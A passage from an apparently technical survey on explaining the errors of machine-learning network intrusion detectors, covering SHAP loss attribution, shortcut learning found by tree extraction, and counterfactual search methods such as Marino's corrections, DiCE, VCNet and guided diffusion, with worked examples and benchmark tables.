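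The student spotted 30 of 48 false positives and 26 of 42 missed attacks, and overturned only 3 of 210 correct verdicts. The paper also contains the figures needed to compare these results with a much simpler rule, which is to distrust any verdict with a probability below 0.9.

| Dataset | False positives: student | False positives: below 0.9 | Missed attacks: student | Missed attacks: below 0.9 |
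|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 91% | 5 of 15 (33%) | 42% |
| NF-UQ-NIDS-v2 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 80% | 9 of 15 (60%) | 79% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 70% | 12 of 12 (100%) | 83% |

The simple rule uses no SHAP values, yet it catches a larger share of the errors in five of the six comparisons. However, it would also flag 52% of the correct alerts in HIKARI-2021 as doubtful, compared with 0.15% and 2.5% in the other two datasets. Since the student could also fall back on the probability in unclear cases, the experiment can't show how much the plots themselves contributed.

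The one comparison that the student won has its own problem, because each missed attack was compared with a group average that already included it. HIKARI-2021 had 7,496 attacks in its balanced test data, and a miss rate of 0.16% gives 12 missed attacks. The student judged 12, so these were all the missed attacks there were, and the group average came from the same 12 records.

The test also contained an unrealistically high proportion of errors. They made up 30% of the records the student saw, whereas only about one "normal" verdict in 200 was wrong in the balanced CIC-IoT-2023 test data. Across the three datasets, the student overturned 1 of the 105 correct "normal" verdicts. At that rate, an analyst who checked 200 "normal" verdicts from CIC-IoT-2023 would raise about two false alarms, and only about one of the 200 would be a missed attack. The student found only a third of the missed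 attacks in this dataset. One mistake is too few to estimate a rate from, but it suggests that results from a sample with so many errors won't carry over to daily work.

### Explaining the penalty instead of the output

SHAP can also analyse an error directly, without comparing the record with past mistakes. Lundberg and colleagues use it to divide the loss, the penalty that training minimises, among the features. A positive share means that the feature increased the detector's error on that record.

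The table divides up the loss on the monitoring tool's record under each possible label, with the mixed averages as a single background record.

| | Label "normal" | Label "attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the background averages | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Share of c | +0.54 | −0.26 |
| Share of e | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| Share of l | +0.34 | −0.16 |
| Loss on this record | 1.39 | 0.29 |

All the signs reverse with the label. The connection count adds most to the error if the traffic was harmless and reduces it most if the traffic was an attack. Subtracting the second column from the first recovers the shares of the score, +0.8, −0.6 and +0.5, which are the same whatever the label. A record with the wrong label therefore gets a plausible explanation of an error that the detector didn't make.

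The method is most useful for detecting problems after deployment. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long operations would take, then ran it on the next three years. Partway through those three years, they deliberately swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the loss share of the "room 6" feature jumped when it happened. The same kind of plot also revealed a real fault that nobody had known about, a temporary configuration problem in the records that affected the general anaesthesia feature.

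Even with correct labels, such a plot may reveal a fault in only one class. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, changed the weight feature of a mortality model from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. The loss shares showed the change clearly among people who had died but not among survivors, because the model treated a higher weight as protective and so became more confident in the correct answer for them. Similarly, a faulty sensor that doubled every connection count would raise the small detector's loss on normal traffic and lower it on attacks.

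Unlike a hospital, which learns the true duration of every operation when it ends, a security team learns the true class of a connection only if somebody investigates it. Analysts mostly investigate alerts, so a loss plot built from their findings could show which features cause false positives but would contain hardly any missed attacks.

A global summary can also explain a detector's loss instead of its output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares methods that explain a model by removing features, and separates them by whether they explain a prediction, the loss on one record or the loss over a whole dataset. SAGE belongs to the last group and divides a model's performance on labelled data among the features. A feature that the detector uses heavily but that doesn't help it classify traffic would have a high mean absolute SHAP value and a SAGE value of about zero. Comparing the two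 values can help find such features, but it requires labels.

### Detectors that learned the laboratory

Loss-based methods can't find a feature that improves predictions for the wrong reason. In a staged dataset, the attacker's address or the time of day may predict the label very well, so it lowers the loss on the test data just as a real sign of an attack would. Finding such shortcuts requires an explanation of the whole detector and a person who knows how the dataset was created.

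*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, which approximates a detector with a small decision tree. Trustee draws a random portion of the training records, typically 30%, and trains a tree to reproduce the detector's outputs on them. It then finds records on which the tree and the detector disagree, adds them with the detector's outputs to the records it draws from, and repeats the process, typically 50 times. It keeps the tree that matches the detector most closely, which is called having the highest fidelity, and cuts it back to the few branches that handle the most records. Trustee repeats this whole procedure several times and returns the tree that agrees best with the others. It never uses the true labels, because the tree only has to copy the detector, including its mistakes.

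One case Jacobs and colleagues studied was Heartbleed, an attack on encrypted connections. The attacker sends a short "heartbeat" message but declares it to be long, and a vulnerable server fills its reply with whatever is in its memory. They trained a random forest on CIC-IDS2017, as many others had done, and it identified Heartbleed perfectly, though the test data contained only three examples. The full tree had 899 nodes. The first rule in the pruned version classified a flow as Heartbleed if the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes.

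This rule is plausible, since the attack does produce large replies. But when the researchers removed that feature and extracted a new tree, the total time between the server's packets separated Heartbleed almost as well. The packet captures showed that these flows had extremely long gaps because whoever staged the attack had kept the connection open between heartbeats. Jacobs and colleagues then used the same attack tool to produce 1,000 new Heartbleed flows, closing the connection after each leak, and the forest missed all of them.

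The new attacks had replies of about the same size as the old ones, so the first rule of the pruned tree would still have caught them. The forest evidently relied on the timing, or on something else that changed when the connection closed, which this tree didn't show. Yet the reported fidelity for this case was 0.99. Measuring fidelity on the original data can't reveal such a difference between the tree and the forest, because large replies and long gaps always occurred together in that data.

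A second case confirms that a tree may reveal only some of a detector's shortcuts. A neural network distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session, and a tree that used just three of those bytes reproduced all its decisions. The three bytes differed for a reason unrelated to VPNs. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the others had, which shifted all the later bytes. But overwriting the three bytes didn't reduce the network's accuracy, because it could use other clues of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing only after the researchers scrambled the first 128 bytes.

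The third case uses CIC-IDS2017 again, with a detector called nPrintML that takes every bit of the packet headers as a feature. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that each router reduces by one. In the test network, attacks came from outside and normal traffic from inside, so the counter indicated where a packet came from. The detector had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.999 on the benchmark. On traffic from a university campus, it recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The labels for the campus traffic came from the alerts of a signature-based detector, so they may contain errors, but hardly enough to explain a result of zero.

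SHAP could have pointed to these shortcuts, since a feature that decides most verdicts will usually get large shares. Jacobs and colleagues object that explanations of single decisions may mislead, depending on which records one examines. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) is milder, reporting that in a later experiment with another time-to-live shortcut, the LIME and SHAP results were consistent with Trustee's but not enough to settle the matter. The researchers collected new data to remove the shortcut, but the models then relied on another, the initial window size of the server's TCP connection. After a further round of data collection, the researchers saw no obvious shortcuts. Trustee is not a neutral standard for judging the other tools either, since *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) found that different tools gave conflicting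 explanations for most of the detectors it examined.

In January 2025 the Trustee team (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues) reported on a wider search in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*. They examined nine models from eight published papers, all reproducible and with F1 scores close to 1. They considered none of the models credible and traced the problem in each case to the training data. They chose the papers through what they call an informal survey, so the result doesn't show how common such problems are in the field, though some of the papers have been cited more than a thousand times.

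The newest work, *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026), tests for shortcuts by retraining detectors instead of explaining them. It uses a dataset of 3.6 million flows from internet-connected devices. The dataset's creators recorded each type of attack in its own time window, and in six of the seven types, 99.5% of the attack flows came from one address. When Roy and Minu added timestamps to the features that describe a flow's behaviour, the average F1 score of a tree-based detector rose from 92.6% to 99.3%. Trees can easily learn a rule such as "between these two times, suspect an attack", but a linear model can't, and its score didn't change.

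Removing all the address features only lowered the tree-based detector's score from 88.4% to 88.1%, even though the single address looks like just as obvious a shortcut. An artefact in the data therefore does not prove that a detector depends on it. Removing the port numbers and protocol details as well raised the score to 92.6%, but results varied so much between runs that this gain is uncertain.

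After that last step, the detectors also found no DNS beaconing, in which malware on an infected device regularly contacts its controller through name lookups. They had found up to 28% of these flows before the extra features were removed. Those features may have been shortcuts or the only real evidence of such an attack in a flow record, and SHAP values would look the same in both cases.

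## Finding the smallest change that corrects a misclassification

SHAP shows which features raised the monitoring tool's score, but not how different the record would have to be for the detector to classify it correctly. Marino and colleagues take a misclassified record and search for the closest record that the detector puts in the first record's true class. They explain the error by the difference between the two records, the correcting change.

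Marino and colleagues reverse the usual adversarial search, starting from a misclassified record and looking for the smallest change that makes the detector classify it correctly. They need labels twice, first to find the misclassified records and then to choose the target class. In a two-class detector the second use is trivial, because the target for a record wrongly classified as "attack" can only be "normal". With three classes, a record wrongly classified as denial of service might be normal traffic or a probe, so the target depends on the label, and a wrong label directs the search to the wrong class.

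Galwaduge and Samarabandu object that the altered records don't give analysts a meaningful alternative to act on. They also object that the method handles only known errors, but this limit comes from how Marino and colleagues used it, not from the mathematics. The user can set any target class, so the same search could find the smallest change that would make the detector classify an unlabelled alert as "normal". The result would describe the detector's decision without implying that the decision was wrong.

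### How the search works

Let x₀ be the misclassified record, x̂ its altered version and ŷ the true class. The problem is to minimise

(x̂ − x₀)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x₀)

on two conditions: the detector must find ŷ the most probable class for x̂, and every feature of x̂ must stay between a lower and an upper bound.

The formula measures the size of the change, which is the sum of the squared changes if the matrix Q has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A larger number on the diagonal makes changes to that feature count more. Numbers off the diagonal can make the measured change smaller when two related features, such as *serror_rate* and *srv_serror_rate* in NSL-KDD, move together, and larger when they move apart. Marino and colleagues rescaled every feature by its mean and standard deviation in the training data. Otherwise, a change of 1 would have the same weight for a byte count in the thousands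 as for an error rate that can't exceed 1.

The bounds are the smallest and largest values of each feature in the training data. They are meant to keep the altered record within the range of real traffic.

The condition on the class is awkward for deep-learning software, which works by following the gradient of a single loss. Marino and colleagues therefore move the condition into the loss:

α · I · H(ŷ, p(y | x̂, w)) + (x̂ − x₀)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x₀).

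H is the cross-entropy, the same penalty as in training, but here the weights w stay fixed and the record changes. The indicator I is 1 while the detector misclassifies x̂ and 0 once it classifies x̂ correctly. While I is 1, the first term pushes the record towards the true class. Once I is 0, only the second term remains, which pulls the record back towards the original. The search therefore settles at the boundary between the classes.

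The constant α sets the strength of the push. If α is too small, the pull towards the original outweighs the push and the record never reaches the boundary. For the monitoring tool's record, with plain squared distances and no bounds, this happens whenever α is below about 0.31.

Categorical features such as the service need one more step, because a gradient search produces fractions. Marino and colleagues round the inputs to the indicator, so the push toward the correct class stops only when the rounded record is classified correctly. The jumps that rounding causes in the indicator don't disrupt the search, because it never uses the indicator's gradient.

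The whole procedure is:

1. Run the trained detector on labelled records and collect one kind of error, such as normal traffic classified as denial of service.
2. For each record, set the true class as the target and minimise the loss within the bounds.
3. Subtract the altered record from the original. A positive difference means that the original value was too high for the true class.
4. Average the differences over the whole group and draw them as bars.

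For a neural network, step 2 may find a change that is smaller than similar changes but not the smallest overall. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) deal with this by starting the search from several random points and keeping the best result.

### Correcting the monitoring tool's alert

The small detector's score is z = 2c + 3e − l − 1, and the monitoring tool's record (c = 0.9, e = 0.1, l = 0) scores 1.1. The target class is "normal", so the score must fall to 0.

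Without bounds, there is a formula for the answer. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give the shortest change that takes a linear score f(x) to a target s as

δ = (s − f(x)) · w / ‖w‖²,

where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² the sum of their squares. Here that is −1.1/14 × (2, 3, −1), or (−0.157, −0.236, +0.079). The largest change is to the SYN errors.

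This answer wrongly makes the share of SYN errors negative and the login value a fraction (0.08). The table shows the results of correcting these faults in different ways.

| | c | e | l | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Shortest change, no limits | 0.743 | −0.136 | 0.079 | 0 |
| The same, with e raised to 0 and l rounded afterwards | 0.743 | 0 | 0 | 0.486 |
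| Search with every feature kept between 0 and 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Search with these limits and a yes-or-no login | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search itself has to enforce the limits, because correcting the first answer afterwards produces a record that still raises an alert. If the SYN error share e can't go below 0, it can fall by only 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.3. Most of the remaining reduction has to come from the connection count c. If the login value must also be 0 or 1, it can only change by a full unit, so the search keeps it unchanged and lowers c to 0.5, which makes the largest change in c rather than e.

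The limits also make the explanation depend on this particular record. Without them, the change is always proportional to the detector's weights, and the record affects only the size of the change. Every false positive would then get the same profile, with SYN errors at the top, even one caused by a tool that produced no SYN errors.

Against the mixed background, e had a SHAP share of −0.6, so the tool's few SYN errors already counted against an attack. That share is negative because SHAP compares the tool's 0.1 with the sample's average of 0.3. The correction lowers e further because fewer errors still mean a lower score. The missing login had a share of +0.5, but the correction leaves it unchanged.

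An unchanged feature may therefore still have mattered. A login, for example, would have lowered the tool's score from 1.1 to 0.1. Wachter and colleagues give the same warning about using counterfactuals to look for discrimination. A decision may have depended on a person's race even if the counterfactual leaves race unchanged, although a counterfactual that changes race does show that the decision depended on it.

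### How the choice of distance changes the answer

To find the smallest change, we must first choose how to compare a change in connection count with a change in login status. Suppose that c, e and l have standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 in a mixed sample of traffic. If we divide each feature's change by its standard deviation, the closest normal record is still c = 0.5, e = 0 and l = 0. But suppose we use the standard deviations for normal traffic alone, and these are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.4. A drop of 0.4 in c then counts as four standard deviations and a login as only two and a half, so the closest normal record becomes c = 0.868, e = 0.088 and l = 1.

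For the same detector and record, one scaling gives the explanation that the tool makes too many connections, and the other gives the explanation that it doesn't log in. A report on a correcting change should therefore state the scaling, just as a report on SHAP values should state the background sample.

Wachter and colleagues show that this search can return impossible values, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they looked for the closest record for which the network predicted an average grade. With unscaled squared distances, the search barely changed the exam score and set race to −1, although it could only be 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search raised the grade average to 8.4, on a scale that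 normally ends at 4. When they also divided by each feature's standard deviation, the search returned a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

To force race to a legal value, they ran the search once for each value and kept the closer result. This takes only two searches for one yes-or-no feature, but NSL-KDD has 3 protocols, 70 services and 11 connection flags, so covering every combination would take 2,310 searches per record. Rounding needs only one search but may not find the closest combination.

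Minimizing squared distance also tends to spread the change over many features, since two changes of 0.1 add half as much to the total as one change of 0.2. Wachter and colleagues prefer to add up the absolute changes, each divided by a measure of how much that feature usually varies, because this tends to leave most features unchanged. An analyst may prefer an even simpler answer, such as lowering c alone to 0.35. This also stops the alert on the monitoring tool, although it is a bigger change by either measure.

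### What the corrections showed on NSL-KDD

Marino and colleagues tested the method on two detectors, a linear classifier and a small neural network. They used only the normal, denial-of-service and probing records of NSL-KDD, which left 124,926 for training and 16,557 for testing. On the test data, the linear classifier had an accuracy of 0.936 (roughly 1,060 errors) and the neural network 0.955 (roughly 745 errors).

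For normal traffic misclassified as denial of service, the two detectors produced similar charts. The original records had too many connections to the same host, too few logins and too short a duration. All had a duration of 0 seconds, which the corrections increased. For denial-of-service attacks misclassified as normal, the charts showed low error rates and a high share of successful logins.

Those charts left out the categorical features. When Marino and colleagues included them for the neural network, the search changed the service in almost all the normal records misclassified as denial of service, most of which had the service "private". It never changed the protocol. They conclude that the network associates "private" with attacks and that the protocol isn't relevant to the error. The first conclusion is reasonable, though the correction can't show whether the association reflects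 real attacks or the way the 1998 simulation was run. The second doesn't follow, because a feature can contribute to an error even if the correction doesn't change it, as the missing login did in the monitoring tool's alert.

Marino and colleagues consider the explanations satisfactory because they match what an expert would expect. Many short connections without a login do look like a flood, but some of the other reasons are less convincing. According to the charts, the misclassified normal records also had too few operations performed as root, the administrator account, although an ordinary web request involves none. Marino and colleagues also don't compare the durations of the misclassified normal records with those of the normal records that the detector got right. That comparison is needed to tell whether duration helps explain the errors, because NSL-KDD records durations in whole seconds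 and a great many harmless connections have a duration of 0.

The agreement between the two detectors is some evidence that the charts reflect the data and not the quirks of one model, but it is weaker than it looks because the linear classifier's chart depends little on individual records. With a linear classifier, the shortest change from one class to another has the same direction for every record, unless the bounds, the rounding or the third class alters it. The chart therefore mostly shows the model's weights, which an engineer could have read directly.

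### When the average misleads

A single correction has an advantage over a set of SHAP values because anyone can check it by giving the altered record to the detector. An average correction loses this advantage. For example, suppose the small detector raises two false alerts, with scores of 0.2 and 2.0. The average of their unlimited corrections lowers a score by 1.1, which corrects the first record but leaves the second at 0.9, still an alert.

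Opposite changes can also cancel when they are averaged. For example, a neural network might flag both very short and very long connections. If half of its false positives need a longer duration and half need a shorter one by the same amount, the average change is zero, and the chart makes duration look irrelevant to the errors. This can happen with nonlinear models like this one, which are the models that most need explaining. It can't happen with the unlimited corrections of a two-class linear detector, as long as false positives and missed attacks are averaged separately, because all the corrections in each group change a given feature in the same direction.

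Marino and colleagues partly guard against this by separating the errors by true and assigned class, and by plotting the individual values for duration and the full distribution for the service. It would be sensible to do the same for every feature whose corrections vary widely. Clustering the corrections before averaging would also help, since one group of false positives may come from monitoring tools and another from a very different source.

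### Values that are possible only one at a time

The bounds apply to each feature separately, so they can't rule out impossible combinations of values. If a host received three connections in the past two seconds, the share with SYN errors can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A record with three connections and an error share of 0.1 lies within both bounds, but no network could produce it. Lowering the connection count would also change the records of the neighbouring connections.

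Wachter and colleagues made a general version of this point about images, arguing that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world" and that this matters at least as much as being close to the original. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) proposed a stricter requirement, that a counterfactual be continuously connected to real labelled data. One that fails this test may owe its class to an artefact of the model rather than to the data. They found a high risk of such "unjustified" counterfactuals in several datasets, and most of the methods they examined didn't distinguish them from justified ones.

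The small detector divides all possible records in two with a single flat boundary, so it can't produce an isolated pocket of "normal" records. A neural network can produce one, and the bounds from the training data wouldn't reveal it. Newer counterfactual generators try to keep the whole record realistic, not just each value.

### A reason for the error or a fragile boundary

Marino and colleagues plotted the misclassified records and their corrected versions together using t-SNE, which places similar records near each other in two dimensions. The two sets overlapped so closely that the corrected records hid the originals. They present this as a sign that the method works, since it found very small changes. It could equally mean that the detector's boundary is fragile, so that a trivial change in almost any direction would have altered the result.

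The map can't be used to choose between these readings, because any record that has changed only slightly will appear next to its original, whatever the reason for the change. A more useful map would include normal records that the detector classified correctly. If the corrected records had moved towards those, the correction would at least be in the direction of real normal traffic.

The existence of a small change that corrects a misclassification does not show that a model has a sensible reason for its decisions. In image recognition, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) found in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* that tiny changes to the images can correct nearly all the errors of networks trained on random labels, even though these networks had learned nothing true about the images.

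Flow records have fewer inputs than images, so correcting a misclassification takes a larger change in each one. Suppose a linear score must fall from 1.1 to 0 and every weight has size 2. With three features, each must change by 0.18. With the 784 pixels of a small image, each must change by only 0.0007, which nobody would notice. NSL-KDD has 122 columns after one-hot encoding, so each must change by 0.0045. A single large change in connection count is a much more plausible reason for the error than any one of a hundred changes that small.

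People don't seem to look for the smallest change when they correct a misclassification. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to correct handwritten digits and doodles that a model had misclassified. The participants' edits were larger than the algorithms' and moved the images closer to typical members of the right class. A similar correction for the monitoring tool would aim for ordinary traffic, perhaps c = 0.2, e = 0.05 and a login, rather than c = 0.5, where the detector gives "attack" and "normal" equal probability. Security analysts may not correct errors the same way, but the smallest change shows where the detector's decision flips without necessarily showing what it should have recognised.

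The method holds the detector fixed and changes only the record. The alert on the monitoring tool would also disappear if the constant in the formula were −2.1 instead of −1. An engineer might well prefer that explanation if the detector raises too many alerts of every kind. Marino and colleagues trained their detectors on equal numbers of normal, denial-of-service and probing records, so two thirds of the training records were attacks. This makes a detector more likely to report an attack than if it had been trained on ordinary traffic. Some of the false positives may be due to this training mix, but a chart of feature changes will always attribute them to the features.

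### Whether adversarial and counterfactual examples differ

The method of Marino and colleagues uses adversarial techniques to explain classifications, and researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations for decisions such as loan refusals, minimise a loss with the same two parts, an error on the target and a distance from the original. They describe the result of one well-known adversarial method as "a counterfactual by a different name". They consider the differences practical, since adversarial methods tend to make tiny changes to many input variables, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real ones.

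Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that, for linear scores and certain settings, a standard counterfactual method and two standard adversarial methods return exactly the same record. They also compared the methods on data about incomes and about defendants released on bail. When a counterfactual method and an adversarial method came from the same family, they ranked the features by size of change in nearly the same order, with average rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00. The experiment let every feature change freely, but counterfactual methods often forbid some changes, which would make the results less alike.

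Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that an explanation must describe changes that are meaningful to people. A person can understand "fewer connections to the same host" but not a list of 784 pixel changes. By this standard, Marino and colleagues' corrections are explanations because they change named flow features.

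Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees and offers a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. It still has counterfactuals, since for any image of a 3 there is a closest image that it calls a 9. But that image really is a 9, so the classifier has no adversarial examples, and the two can't be the same thing. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified but only has to be close enough to the original, whereas a counterfactual must be as close as possible and may or may not be misclassified.

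The table applies the first of these criteria to an intrusion detector.

| Original record | Detector's class after the change | True class after the change | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, wrongly flagged | Normal | Normal | No |
| Attack, correctly flagged | Normal | Attack | Yes |
| Attack, correctly flagged | Normal | Normal | No |
| Attack, missed | Attack | Attack | No |

The first and last rows describe what Marino and colleagues do. If the original label is right and the change is too small to alter the record's true class, their corrected records are not adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, even though the paper's title calls the approach adversarial.

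This definition covers only inputs that have a true class, and a flow record alone may not determine that class. The monitoring tool's record could equally have come from an attacker's scan, and the altered record would have the values c = 0.5, e = 0 and l = 0 in either case. The altered record is correctly classified if the traffic came from the tool, but it is an adversarial example if the traffic came from an attacker and is still part of a scan.

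Other researchers separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples differently. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses plausibility as the criterion, because an adversarial image often reaches the target class and stays close to the original without changing anything a person would recognise. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) use the size of the change. They run counterfactual searches while training a model, and use the intermediate steps as adversarial examples if no feature has changed by more than a set limit, and the finished results as explanations. A tiny change that corrects a false positive would be adversarial under their rule but not under Freiesleben's.

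When diagnosing a detector, whether the altered record truly belongs to the class the detector gives it matters more than whether it is called a counterfactual or an adversarial example. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested what influences this in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*. Using decisions about credit, law school and reoffending, they looked for changes that would alter both the model's output and the true class. They compared three counterfactual methods with three adversarial ones. One method of each kind usually gave the best results, so a method's field of origin was a poor guide to how well it worked.

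Leemann and colleagues found that the quality of the model mattered more than the distance measure, which had only a slight effect. When they randomly reversed a quarter of the training labels, accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but more of the altered records were misclassified. Training the model to resist small changes helped a great deal on one dataset and less on the others. Altmeyer and colleagues also got better counterfactuals by changing how the model was trained. Across nine datasets, their method made counterfactuals 16% less implausible on average by one measure and 25% by another, though the results varied widely and none of the data was network traffic.

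These results suggest that a team whose corrections look strange should examine its detector and training labels before it adjusts the search. The results may not fully apply to intrusion detection, however. Leemann and colleagues had no experts to judge the altered records, so they simulated expert judgment with a program that found the five most similar records and took a majority vote. That program always assigns identical records the same true class, while an analyst who knows which machine sent the traffic may assign them different ones.

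## Generating counterfactual records that could occur on a network

A counterfactual search with "normal" as the target class can explain any alert without a true label, but it usually has more than one possible answer. For the monitoring tool's record (c = 0.9, e = 0.1, l = 0), lowering the connection count c to 0.3 brings the score to −0.1, and so does lowering c only to 0.8 and adding a login. With 41 features there are far more possibilities, and many describe traffic that no network could carry. Generation methods differ mainly in how they choose among these counterfactuals.

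### Measuring the quality of a counterfactual

According to *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026), a counterfactual should reach another class with a minimal change, and it should often alter only a few features. Researchers measure these and other qualities separately.

Validity is the share of alerts for which a method produces a record in the target class. If a method returns k records for each alert, 1-validity is the share of alerts with at least one success, and k-validity is the average number of successes per alert. Sparsity is usually the number of changed features, so a lower figure is better. Proximity is the total size of the changes.

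Plausibility is harder to measure. One common measure is the local outlier factor, which compares how densely real records surround the counterfactual with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. The factor is about 1 when the two densities are similar and larger when the counterfactual is more isolated, so a plausible counterfactual should have a factor whose logarithm is close to 0.

Diversity is measured over a whole batch of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, a standard measure is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 for identical records and approaches 1 as they move apart. If d is the sum of the absolute differences between features, the two counterfactuals above are 1.5 apart and have a diversity of 0.84. Replacing the counterfactual that includes a login with one where c = 0.34, e = 0.1 and l = 0 lowers the diversity to 0.075, because both records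 then show the analyst nearly the same change.

These goals conflict. Lowering c alone is the sparsest change that gets the record past the monitoring tool, but the resulting record still has no login, unlike most normal traffic. A typical normal record would be more plausible but would differ from the original in all three features.

### How DiCE, VCNet and guided diffusion search

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) extends the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, so that it looks for several records at once. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, minimise

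(1/k) Σ yloss(x̂ᵢ) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(x̂ᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(x̂₁, …, x̂ₖ),

where x is the alert's record, the x̂ᵢ are the counterfactuals, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. For numerical features, the distance is the average of the scaled absolute changes that Wachter and colleagues prefer. A changed category counts as 1.

The term yloss is the penalty for missing the target class. For the target "normal" and a log-odds score z, it is max(0, 1 + z), which reaches zero only once z falls to −1, an attack probability of about 0.27. This pushes DiCE's records some way past the decision boundary, whereas the search for a correcting change ends on it. DiCE starts from random records and follows the gradient for up to 5,000 steps. The formula doesn't include sparsity, so DiCE modifies the records afterwards to increase it. Users can also freeze features or limit their ranges.

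*VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) avoids a separate search for each alert by training the classifier together with a conditional variational autoencoder. In the autoencoder, an encoder network compresses each record into a few numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds the record from those numbers and a class. To explain an alert, the encoder compresses its record and the decoder rebuilds it with the class "normal". This is very fast, but the detector may still classify the rebuilt record as an attack. A team also can't add VCNet to a detector it has already trained.

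Diffusion models learn to produce realistic records by removing noise. In the standard formulation, the noisy version of a numerical record x₀ after t steps is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Galwaduge and Samarabandu adapted this to flow records, with a separate kind of noise for categories such as the protocol. Their method works like this:

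1. Add noise to training records in up to 2,500 steps, and train a network to undo the steps.
2. Add noise to the alert's record.
3. Remove the noise step by step, each time also shifting the record in the direction that reduces its error on the target class and its distance from the original.
4. Repeat with different noise to get more counterfactuals, and check each one with the detector.

They then shortened the process by distillation, in which a second network learns to do in one step what the first does in two. Repeating this brought the number of steps down to 250.

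Both VCNet and diffusion produce realistic records because they have learned what the data look like. However, *Faithful Model Explanations Through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* warns that explanations which get their realism from a separate model may look plausible without describing the classifier faithfully. For example, if normal traffic differs from a flood in 18 features, a generator may change all 18 even if the detector uses only two.

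### How the methods performed on network traffic

Galwaduge and Samarabandu compared eight methods in 2025 and believe theirs was the first such comparison for intrusion detection. They used UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-DDoS2019, a dataset of distributed denial-of-service attacks, and explained five random pools of 1,000 attack records from each. The table shows the averages for three of the methods.

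| Dataset and method | Alerts with a valid counterfactual | Features changed | Log of outlier factor | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 (34 features): DiCE | 99% | 33.2 | 6.82 | 2.14 |
| VCNet | 97% | 34.0 | 1.59 | under 0.00001 |
| Distilled diffusion | 100% | 17.9 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CIC-DDoS2019 (32 features): DiCE | 4% | 3.8 | 0.74 | 2.80 |
| VCNet | 97% | 20.2 | 1.05 | under 0.00001 |
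| Distilled diffusion | 99% | 16.3 | 0.15 | 1.65 |
| CIC-IDS2017 (49 features): DiCE | 100% | 3.6 | 0.15 | 35.93 |
| VCNet | 93% | 30.0 | 0.40 | under 0.00001 |
| Distilled diffusion | 100% | 30.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Distilled diffusion is the most dependable of the three methods, but it isn't the best on every dataset. On CIC-IDS2017, DiCE's counterfactuals were just as valid, more plausible and far sparser, but slower to generate. Explaining the 1,080 alerts in the earlier base-rate example would take DiCE almost 11 hours, compared with about 10 minutes for distilled diffusion.

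DiCE's results vary widely, perhaps partly because of its settings. Galwaduge and Samarabandu attribute its strange records to random perturbations, which suggests that they used a variant that picks features at random rather than the gradient search described above. According to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), that variant changes more features as the user requests more counterfactuals. On UNSW-NB15, requesting only one record might have changed fewer than 33 of the 34 features.

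Even 18 changes are a lot for an analyst to read, and 31 are hardly a minimal explanation. The count may be too high, though, if it includes tiny differences introduced when the program scaled values and converted them back. In a sample that Galwaduge and Samarabandu print, the shortest packet in an original record is 580.999972 bytes long, evidently 581 before scaling.

The near-perfect validity of distilled diffusion also needs careful interpretation, because it requires only one generated record per alert to be classified as benign. The average number of such records per batch was 5.0 on UNSW-NB15 and 3.9 on CIC-DDoS2019. If a batch held ten records, as in the paper's example, the detector still classified half or more of them as attacks on average. Anyone using the method has to check every record before showing it to an analyst.

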